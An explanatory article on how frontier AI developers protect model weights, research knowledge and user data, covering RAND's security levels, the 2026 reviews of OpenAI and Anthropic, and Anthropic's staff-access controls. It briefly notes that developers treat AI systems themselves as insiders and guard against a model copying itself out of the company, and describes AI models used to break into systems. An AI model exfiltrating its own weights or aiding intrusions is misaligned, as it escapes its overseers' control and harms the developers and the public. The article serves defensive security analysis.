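# Access controls, encryption and data protection for frontier AI models

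## What is protected, and from whom

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers train it by passing very large amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, which produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with this file and enough hardware can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their most capable models on guarded servers and sell only access to them. A customer sends a request over the internet and the model computes an answer, while the weights stay on the server. The companies also collect their users' conversations, which are valuable too.

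The tools for protecting both are older than AI, and banks and hospitals use them too. Access controls are rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may reach a system or file, and for which purpose. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Data protection covers which personal data an organisation keeps, for how long, and who may see it. The main differences for AI developers are that an outsider can gain more from one stolen file and that there is less anyone can do about the theft afterwards.

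### The four assets

A developer has four things to protect: the weights, the research knowledge that went into them, the use of the running model, and user data.

A model's weights contain the result of nearly everything expensive in its development. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning the structure it had before training. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a skilled thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

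A stolen copy also lacks most of the developer's safeguards, because request filters, monitoring and the power to close an account all depend on the developer's servers. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, but whoever holds them can train the refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes this problem for models whose developers publish the weights, and predicts similar risks from stolen ones. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but the loss can't be undone because anyone who has saved the file can keep it or post it elsewhere.

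It is harder to establish how often this happens. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of outright theft as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

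Research knowledge means training recipes, ways of cleaning data, and tricks that make a model cheaper to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, compares its theft with the theft of weights. Stolen weights give a thief one model to use now, while stolen knowledge helps with every model the thief later builds. The gain can be large, since between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. But a training recipe is of little direct use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although the thief could still sell it.

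Knowledge is also harder to guard than weights. A weights file can run to terabytes and stay on a few servers, whereas an idea sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in the study's workshop thought that something as important as the attention mechanism, the design idea underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Once a rival has learned an idea, the developer cannot take it back. The damage is limited, though, because others may find the same idea independently, in some cases within weeks.

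Misuse of the running model is a different kind of loss because the developer still controls the model. Someone who steals an account, or words requests to get past the model's safeguards, can get dangerous help only while their access lasts. The developer can close the account and fix the hosted model for all users at once. But the developer can't take back answers the model has already given, and in bulk these can be valuable as training data. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three US security agencies accuse China-based AI companies of training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

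When user data leaks, the harm falls mostly on people outside the company. Users paste in medical questions, contracts and unreleased source code, and a breach lets a stranger read this material, publish it or use it for blackmail. The company cannot make a diagnosis or a trade secret private again the way it can reset a password. The surest protection is for the data never to reach the company, but this makes misuse harder to prevent. People who run a published model on their own computer send their data to nobody, so nobody can monitor how they use the model.

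### Encryption and keys

Encryption uses a key, which is a long random number, to turn readable data into what looks like noise. A computer with the key can reverse the change almost at once, but an attacker without it has to guess the key. The *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, recommends strong standards such as AES-256 for stored weights. An AES-256 key has 256 bits, so there are 2^256 (about 10^77) possible keys, far too many for any computer to try in turn.

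Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is stored on a disk or in a backup. Data in transit is moving between a user and a server, or between two servers, and is encrypted by TLS, the protocol that also secures web browsing. Data in use is whatever a processor is working on.

Data is harder to protect in use than in storage or in transit. To answer a question, a model turns the user's words into numbers and combines them with its weights in billions of multiplications. In an ordinary server, the chip needs the actual numbers for this, so the server decrypts the weights as it loads them into memory and decrypts the user's message when it arrives. Both are readable in memory while the model runs, and a commercial model runs all day. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, focuses mainly on the privileged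 software underneath: the operating system, and the hypervisor that divides one physical machine among several cloud customers. Whoever controls that software can potentially read the memory. *Confidential computing*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the same warning about personal data and adds that an intruder could also alter it. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by using hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated during processing.

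The other weakness of encryption is the key. Once a file of several terabytes is encrypted, its owner can guard a 32-byte key instead of the whole file. This is an improvement if the key stays somewhere safe, and RAND counts a key management system (a separate, closely guarded service that stores keys and hands them out under fixed rules) among the fairly basic measures. But a thief who has both the encrypted file and the key can read the file as easily as its owner can, without searching through the 10^77 possible keys.

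A thief often does not need the encryption key, because a system that decrypts weights for authorised staff will decrypt them for anyone who logs in as authorised staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate 44 ways of stealing research knowledge. Exposed credentials (passwords or access tokens left where outsiders can find them) and social engineering (tricking a person into giving access) were among those rated feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. The ratings reflect the judgement of about twenty people, not a count of incidents. Still, a plausible explanation is that such attacks succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes and need little skill.

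### How access control works

Suppose an engineer needs to load an unreleased model for a test. The engineer must first authenticate, or prove their identity, ideally with a physical security key as well as a password, so that a fake login page cannot capture everything an impostor would need. Authorisation is a separate step, in which the system checks whether the engineer's role covers loading this model on this machine for this purpose.

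Under the principle of least privilege, the engineer then gets only the access the job requires. Testing a model means sending it prompts and reading the answers, so the engineer can be allowed to start the model on a test server and query it, but not to open or copy the weights file. According to RAND, few tasks involving weights require free read access to the whole file. In a careful set-up, the key management system gives the decryption key to the server and never to the engineer, and the engineer's permission lapses when the test ends. A log records who loaded which model, where and when.

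If someone steals the engineer's login during the test, authentication and authorisation no longer help, because the thief passes both checks. Least privilege still limits the damage, because the thief can query the model but can't copy it unless they find a way to widen their access, which RAND lists as a separate attack method. If a person or program is monitoring the log, the security team may notice that the engineer's account is being used at three in the morning from an unfamiliar laptop.

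The Frontier Model Forum recommends several additional controls relevant to this case. Two-party control, which the Forum calls quorum-based access, requires two administrators to cooperate on any critical action, so one stolen login is not enough. Separation of duties would keep the person who loads models from also editing the logs. Under "zero trust", the system keeps checking the user and the device, on the assumption that an attacker may already be inside the company's network.

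### The range of attackers

How much protection a developer needs depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes for research knowledge.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
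| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opening |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders |
| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

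RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to hold off one class of attacker. Security reviews have put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*.

The classes mark points on a continuous scale, and there is less evidence about the higher ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about what attackers in classes 1 to 3 can do, but disagreed much more about classes 4 and 5, where secrecy is greatest. The strongest states can run more than a hundred class 4 operations a year. For scale, RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The companies seem to take the higher classes seriously. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired from the CIA to counter foreign espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence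 to fight state espionage*).

Insiders fit the scale badly because a disgruntled researcher has far fewer resources than a criminal syndicate but starts with a badge, a login and knowledge of where things are. RAND puts insiders in class 3 because robust defence against them takes an investment comparable to that for other attackers in the class, though the measures only partly overlap. Insiders are also a useful model for other attacks, since an outsider using a stolen login appears in the system much like an employee.

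Developers disagree on how strictly to guard against insiders. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google judges that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the risk of staff misusing the dangerous capabilities it tracks. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers have controls that bind every employee, including the chief executive. Anthropic also counts AI systems among the insiders to watch, and Google similarly lists a model copying itself out of the company as something security should prevent. Anthropic's recommendation applies to more capable systems than most of those Google has in mind, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks, but the two positions still reflect different degrees of trust in a company's own people.

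### Why safety decisions depend on security

If tests suggest that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer may withhold it, offer it only to vetted customers, or add filters that block dangerous requests. These measures protect only the developer's own copy and don't restrict a criminal group or foreign agency that has stolen another. Thieves also lack a company's reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

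Developers' own policies accept this dependence. Google says it protects weights because their release or tampering with them may allow someone to remove the safeguards and gain access to the dangerous capability. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic treated barriers to misuse and protection against theft as two parts of one commitment. If a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's current policy asks the developer for a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely.

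Google says that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them, and that strong protection brings limited benefit where a similar model is already public with weaker protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that publicly downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the misuse of such models a matter of shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release. So good security probably delays wider access to many capabilities by months. That delay is valuable if defenders use it, for instance to repair the software flaws that a new model can find, but an early theft would end it.

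## RAND's security levels and the 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

How long good security can delay a theft depends on which attackers it can stop. RAND's 2024 scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, is widely used to measure this. The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had been rated at or just below SL3. That is too low to rely on against government hackers. How seriously to take the rating depends partly on how RAND made the scale.

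### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the study's conclusion). Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, and four more had worked at such companies earlier. The other fourteen were government security specialists, people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. Because more than half had experience at frontier AI companies, the study's picture of how developers handle weights is probably realistic, but the companies' own staff also had a large say in what counts as good security.

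RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Several categories are familiar from any office network, such as running malicious code, stealing logins, and breaking or bypassing access controls. Physical entry, tampering with a supplier's product, picking up signals that leak from equipment, and bribing or blackmailing staff usually take more resources. One category covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The methods range from password guessing to a military takeover. The report includes a method if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

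The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each of the five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The imagined victim was an average technology company with only basic security. A method counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not as averages.

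RAND used these scores to help define the levels. A defence against a method belongs in the level that matches the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for classes 1 to 3 and higher for class 4 or 5, so a company aiming only for SL3 can leave those eight undefended. RAND then revised the lists of measures with the experts, partly to add overlapping layers of defence in case one fails.

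### What each level claims

| Level | What a system at this level can do | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateurs | Login with more than a password, least privilege, access logs |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Best practice everywhere, outside security reviews, central control of copies |
| SL3 | Likely thwart crime syndicates and insiders | Insider-threat programme, copy-resistant access to weights, two independent layers of security |
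| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading state hackers | Critical protections in hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Complete network isolation, protection fit for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 is larger than it may look because SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

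RAND also makes a weaker claim about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim this for SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, though a draft SL5 standard now exists. At the time, RAND saw no way to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods, and it expected that companies would need help from the national security community.

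RAND's definitions apply to individual systems rather than whole companies. RAND had five settings in mind: training, research, a company's internal use of its models, public access over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. A developer may protect the weights well on its training cluster but badly on its research servers, and a thief needs only one copy. A statement that a company is "at SL3" is therefore best read as meaning that its least secure copy of the weights meets SL3.

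### From a guarded server to an isolated network

Under RAND's SL2 rules for storing weights, the developer keeps them only on servers, encrypts them, and holds all the keys in a key management system. It also tracks the copies on its network. A stolen laptop would then contain no weights, but an engineer with permission to read the weights could still take them, as could anyone with that engineer's login.

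At SL3, the developer keeps the weights on dedicated machines and manages their storage centrally. Staff can use a model only through software that makes copying the weights difficult, and the most sensitive steps require approval from more than one person. But the barriers are still mostly software, and a state agency may know of a flaw that the software's maker hasn't found.

At SL4, RAND therefore no longer trusts ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The developer isolates the weight store and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave (an egress limit). The larger the weight file, the longer it takes to steal. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to get out, even if the thief controlled every program on the server, which would give the security team time to notice.

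RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The two sides may have been thinking of different kinds of work. A model's written answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a limit need not slow a chat service, but it could seriously delay researchers who move whole models between machines.

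At SL5, the developer stores weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. Even people with approved access can't carry large amounts of data out of the room. The developer also keeps no backup method for recovering a lost key, since a thief could use it too. RAND makes an exception for the copies that answer customers, which have to be reachable from the internet and are therefore the most exposed and the hardest to isolate. For these, RAND recommended developing a new device modelled on hardware security modules, which are sealed units that use a key without revealing it.

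SL4 requires organisational changes as well as technical ones. The developer vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and puts preventing leaks ahead of other goals. These measures are hard for a company to adopt while it is racing its competitors, and RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would greatly disrupt productivity and culture.

### Extending the scale to research knowledge

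An egress limit offers almost no protection for an idea that fits into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore built a separate scale for research knowledge, with levels ISL1 to ISL5 (the I stands for "insight"). They used a similar method, with ten experts meeting in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten more taking part remotely. The experts gave yes-or-no judgements on whether each kind of attack was feasible, and the researchers combined these into a five-point score.

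Model weights are somewhat harder to steal because the files are so large, but some of the most valuable ideas are also the easiest to pass on. One example in the study is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. The principle takes one sentence to explain, but a company that had stolen it before publication could have made all its later models more useful.

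A thief can get the same training recipe by copying code, stealing a document or getting a developer to talk. A competitor can also partly infer a model's design from its test results, answers and response times. The study therefore describes a complete set of protections for each level, rather than matching particular defences to particular types of idea.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people and machines hold all of it. At ISL3 a developer formally classifies its information, splits its network into segments and runs an insider-threat programme. ISL4 and ISL5 add shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. According to the study, these measures are likely to harm productivity more than equivalent protection of weights would. Research depends on researchers talking to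 one another, which these measures restrict, whereas protecting weights restricts the people who handle the files.

A developer can choose different security levels for its model weights and its research knowledge. The study gives the example of a company that thinks spies are more likely to go after its weights, so it chooses SL4 for them and only ISL2 for its research knowledge. Combining low security for weights with high security for research knowledge makes less sense, since stolen weights reveal some of the methods behind them.

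### The December 2026 ratings

The *Financial Times* based its report on security reviews of the two companies. The rating came from two unnamed people who knew the results, according to Georgakopoulos (2026) in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched security at both developers, told the newspaper that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

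Anthropic disputed the paper's description of the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Faisal adds that Reuters could not independently verify the *Financial Times* report, and that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable. Outsiders can't see many SL3 measures, such as how many people can reach the weights, whether a second person has to approve access, and whether anyone reads the logs. Reviewers without inside access have to rely on published documents, interviews and what they can observe from the internet. They may rate a company too low because they miss controls it hasn't disclosed, or too high because they believe what it has published. So it would be unwise to read much into the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3.

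The broader finding, that neither company can reliably stop a capable state, doesn't depend on that difference. Anthropic has said much the same about itself. In an August 2026 risk report, it put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its safeguards. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so their exclusion may be part of what "just below" refers to.

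Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, dates the break-in to July and says the researchers took control of two employee accounts. Harjas argues that if a start-up can do this within hours, a state could easily steal a company's secrets, so American companies should not push AI further until their security can withstand states.

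The incident supports only part of this argument. Taking over employee accounts is a serious breach that directly threatens the research knowledge in the code and documents employees can open. Weights are better protected if the SL3 measures are in place, because an employee's login should not be enough to copy them. The break-in does not show whether OpenAI had those measures, but it does show that a very small team could gain the access of an ordinary employee, which is the point at which defences against insiders have to start working.

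Earlier outside judgements were less specific but are consistent with the 2026 reviews. Many of the experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study thought that plenty of organisations already used many of the study's measures, especially those at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly thought that most frontier developers might already meet many of the requirements at their own lower levels. Both descriptions fit a company that has done the basics and only part of SL3. Neither study rated a named company, so they can't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic have improved since 2024.

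The ratings also cover only the security of model weights. The ynet article *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explains that the main worry is theft of the models, not a leak of users' personal details or conversations. A company could reach SL4 for its weights and still store chat histories carelessly.

In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen also says that better security would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving staff less access to sensitive information. All three are among RAND's measures for the higher levels, and all could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Unlike voluntary effort, a requirement would let a company accept the delay without losing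 ground to domestic competitors. Rosen wants the government to contribute too, with classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, since a company can hardly prepare for methods that only intelligence agencies know about.

### How far to trust the scale

RAND did not design the levels for grading companies. It says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and accepts that a company may reach the same goals in other ways. There is no published pass-or-fail test, so two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a company has reached SL3.

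Reviewers could also mean different things when they ask whether a company meets SL3. One might check whether the company has the listed measures, which is fairly easy with access to its systems. Another might ask whether the company would actually stop a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee, which is how SL3 is defined but is much harder to establish. One successful attack would not disprove the claim, because a system that can "likely" stop such attackers may still fail sometimes. The absence of known breaches is also weak evidence, since by RAND's account most advanced state-linked hacking groups operate for years before anyone discovers them. Expert judgement is therefore the main evidence that the measures provide the intended protection.

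That judgement is more solid for the lower levels than for the higher ones. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The December ratings fall around SL3, where the disagreement was still modest, so they are more meaningful than a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 would be.

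The scale also gives each class of attacker a budget for a single operation, but states prepare tools in advance and use them many times. In RAND's example, a flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy. An agency that already has one can use it again for far less. An estimate of what it would cost to break into a company can therefore make the company look safer from states than it is.

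The most serious problem is that attackers now have capable AI. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of its Claude models over the previous months. According to CyberScoop's summary, the report concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. In one case, a group of Chinese undergraduates produced tools for exploiting software flaws. The report says it covers the most notable cases, not typical ones, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of how common such misuse is. However, except in one case of illicit distillation, the people involved used only Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the Fable and Mythos classes.

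Suppose AI makes one of the eight methods that only states could use in 2024 feasible for a criminal gang, raising the method's score for class 3 from 1 to 2. Under RAND's rule for assigning measures, the defence against it would then move from SL4 to SL3. A company without that defence would no longer meet SL3, even though its systems hadn't changed. A 2026 rating based on the 2024 lists may therefore be too generous, even if the reviewers had full access.

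AI probably doesn't make criminals as capable as states. It helps most with finding and exploiting software flaws. An intelligence agency can also bribe an engineer, get its own candidate hired, or tamper with hardware before delivery, which a lone criminal with a good model still can't easily do. So SL4's software measures may soon be necessary against criminals, while its measures against spies and compromised suppliers remain mainly a defence against states.

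For SL5, its highest level, RAND asks for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret material. But a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems during a test with US intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Finding a flaw in a test is easier than stealing something past guards and monitoring, but if a model can find flaws in government systems, matching their standard gives less assurance than it seemed to in 2024. However, developers can test their own systems as the agencies did, and fix the flaws the model finds before an attacker does.

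## Anthropic's controls on staff access to model weights

Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how it guards its weights from its own staff and from anyone posing as them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards that it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. One part of ASL-3 covers misuse of the running model, and the other, the ASL-3 Security Standard, covers theft of the weights. ASL-3 doesn't correspond exactly to RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

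Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these controls. The company's policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the Level 3 standard as a precaution.

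### Which thieves the standard covers

The goal is for Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Under the standard, "most attackers" means hacktivists (people who break into computers for a political cause), criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

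The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example by recruiting an employee or combining attacks in a new way. It also does not cover roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build attacks on previously unknown software flaws.

In 2025 Anthropic justified these exclusions by arguing that such attackers would gain little from the model. ASL-3 is meant for a model that helps novices, and a state with its own weapons scientists already has expertise. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to a state's ability to do harm. This is a sensible way to decide how much security a model needs, but it assumes that nobody else gets the stolen copy. Another thief could steal the weights from a state agency, or the agency could pass them to a group that would gain a great deal from them.

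The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a regular assessment of catastrophic risks from the company's models, gives a different reason, saying that stopping such attackers would take security investments beyond what Anthropic had achieved. Stopping states is not urgent if they gain little from the weights, but if Anthropic is unable to stop them, the danger grows with every more capable model.

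The 2025 reason is now hard to defend for the company's best models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the Mythos model as capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers.

### Routes to the weights

Anthropic considered six routes a thief might use. Four of them give the thief a foothold: infecting or stealing an employee's laptop or phone, tampering with third-party software that Anthropic uses, breaking into an office or coercing someone who works there, and attacking the company's cloud servers. A foothold usually gives limited access, so the thief must gain further permissions to reach the weights. The thief must then get the file out of the building or the cloud. A defence at any of these stages can stop the theft.

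Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls against these routes. It describes many of the controls as established practice at other security-conscious organisations. Its egress limits are more experimental. The controls include honeypots, which are decoy systems or files that no employee has a reason to access, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), included fake model weights as bait.

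The standard anticipated that 5–10% of employees would need to work on security, though headcount is a better measure of effort than of results. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2%, which is barely within that range and includes people in "security-adjacent" roles.

### One request for weight access

An Anthropic engineer may need to open a weights file to find out why a server fails to load it. Under two-party control, the engineer doesn't already have permission to do this and has to request it.

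The engineer first uses a physical security key, a small device that answers a fresh mathematical challenge at each login. The key ties its answer to the real website's address. A fake login page has a different address, so it can't obtain an answer that works on the real site, even if the engineer types a password into it.

Next the engineer has to justify the request. This gives the approver something to check, such as whether the engineer has a loading fault to fix, and leaves a record for any later investigation. A second person then has to authorise the access at the time of the request, so nobody can collect approvals in advance. If the second person agrees, the engineer can open the file for a limited period, after which the permission expires automatically.

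Expiring permissions limit what an attacker can do with a stolen account. If the engineer needs the file for two hours a week, a permanent permission would give the account direct access to the weights for all 168 hours. With expiry, it has that access about 1% of the time. Anthropic adds that the security team has less to monitor.

An outsider who has taken over one employee's account now has to deceive another employee, and a disgruntled engineer needs an accomplice or a convincing pretext. But the protection depends on how carefully the approver reviews each request. If approvers get many requests a week and nearly all of them are legitimate, they may start approving them out of habit. A refusal rate would help people outside the company judge how careful the reviews are, but Anthropic's descriptions of the system don't include one.

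Two-party control also covers only requests made by people. The servers that answer customers need the weights continuously, and staff cannot approve every load. The security of these servers depends on the software they run and on who can change it.

### Approved software and reviewed code

In its 2024 plans, Anthropic intended to enforce software allowlisting on every employee device, with a strict process for approving anything that staff wanted to install. Under allowlisting, a device runs only the programs on an approved list. Traditional antivirus software blocks only programs known to be harmful, but allowlisting also stops new malware, whether it arrives by email or on a USB stick.

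Anthropic claims only that allowlisting, together with software that watches for suspicious behaviour, blocks "less sophisticated malware". An attacker can get past the list by taking over a program already on it, or by tampering with a program before Anthropic receives it. Anthropic's remedies include installing security updates promptly and checking the origin of outside software. Engineers at an AI company write and run new programs every day, so the list presumably needs an exception for their code, which would itself need guarding.

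Two-party control is itself software, so someone who could quietly alter its code could remove the need for a second approver. Anthropic therefore requires engineers to cryptographically sign every change to the code behind its security systems and to code stores that contain weights. An engineer signs with a private key that nobody else should hold, and the signature stops matching if anyone alters the change afterwards. An intruder who gets into the code store can't add a change under an engineer's name without also stealing that engineer's key.

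A dishonest engineer can put a valid signature on a harmful change, so Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes and makes a particular team responsible for the most critical parts of the code. Its build system, which turns code into running programs, also checks signatures, so it is harder to swap in a different program after the review.

AI models increasingly review code changes at Anthropic. In May 2025 Claude helped with routine changes, mostly to less sensitive files. Anthropic says that by August 2026 automated review covered changes to infrastructure code before they took effect. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers from the company's August disclosures that humans no longer do most of its code reviews. A model has an advantage over a busy colleague because it can read every change without getting tired. But AI also writes much of the code at leading developers,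 and a reviewer based on the same model that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes.

### The dispute over insiders

The standard includes employees among the attackers it covers, but a footnote excludes many of them by limiting coverage to what Anthropic calls basic insiders. These are people who have neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, who have permanent access to such systems or can request temporary access.

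Whether an insider is basic or sophisticated depends entirely on access, although the names suggest a difference in skill. The engineer with the loading fault is a sophisticated insider because the engineer may file a request. A receptionist who may not file one is a basic insider, even if the receptionist is a gifted hacker.

Anthropic widened this exclusion in the same month that it activated the standard. Its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's list of policy changes, a new version on 14 May 2025 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The company called the revision minor, but under the earlier wording it would apparently have had to be highly protected against an engineer who acted alone and stole the weights for money.

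Critics say the exclusion reaches well beyond Anthropic's own staff. The company offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If employees of these companies have authorised access to the weights, they also count as sophisticated insiders, even though their employers may compete with Anthropic. One critic estimated that hundreds of people had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, but acknowledged that the number might be only in the tens, depending on whom the partners authorise. Because the standard covers corporate espionage, a reader could easily assume that it covers espionage by a rival that also runs the servers.

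An Anthropic employee replied that the standard's scope includes people at partner companies who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. The employee had not followed every detail of how Anthropic vetted its partners, but had the impression that the company met the standard against these people. The employee added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an excluded attacker as a security incident. The critic accepted that permission to use weights on one machine is different from permission to move them to another, but still thought the policy gave readers the wrong impression.

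The critics are right that "sophisticated" is a misleading name for anyone who can request access, and a definition that excludes so many people shouldn't be in a footnote. How much the exclusion matters depends on how many people at Anthropic and its partners have this access or can request it. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for access and protection against insiders. The remaining risk might be tolerable with a few dozen closely watched people, but it would be much harder to accept with several hundred. Anthropic could probably publish a rough count of these people without helping a thief much.

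Two-party control still applies to the employees whom the footnote excludes from the standard. Anthropic doesn't claim that this defence against them is good enough, and when it activated ASL-3, it promised to keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders. Google, by contrast, judges that its existing measures already deal with misuse by staff.

The exclusion also creates a practical difficulty, because a criminal gang, which the standard covers, may steal the login of an engineer who can request the weights. The gang would then send the same request from the same account as the engineer. To stop the gang, Anthropic has to rely on signs that someone is using the account from a different location or device.

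### Ten controls against a thief with stolen access

Several of the ten controls that Anthropic listed in February 2026 monitor for such signs. The August edition lists the same ten, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The controls are easiest to understand in terms of what the attacker has already obtained.

| What the attacker has | Control | What the control does |
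|---|---|---|
| An employee's password | Hardware security keys | Prevents a fake login page from collecting a usable login |
| A working login, but on another computer | Device authorisation | Admits only approved devices that Anthropic manages |
| A malicious program on a staff laptop | Software allowlisting | Stops the program from running |
| One employee's whole account | Two-party control | Requires approval from a second employee |
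| Stolen credentials, used from elsewhere | Network source policies | Rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks |
| A stolen login to a powerful cloud account | Short sessions | Requires a new login every hour |
| A less sensitive server | Network segmentation | Separates it from more sensitive systems |
| A way to copy the weights inside the cloud | Storage restrictions | Blocks writing them outside Anthropic's perimeter |
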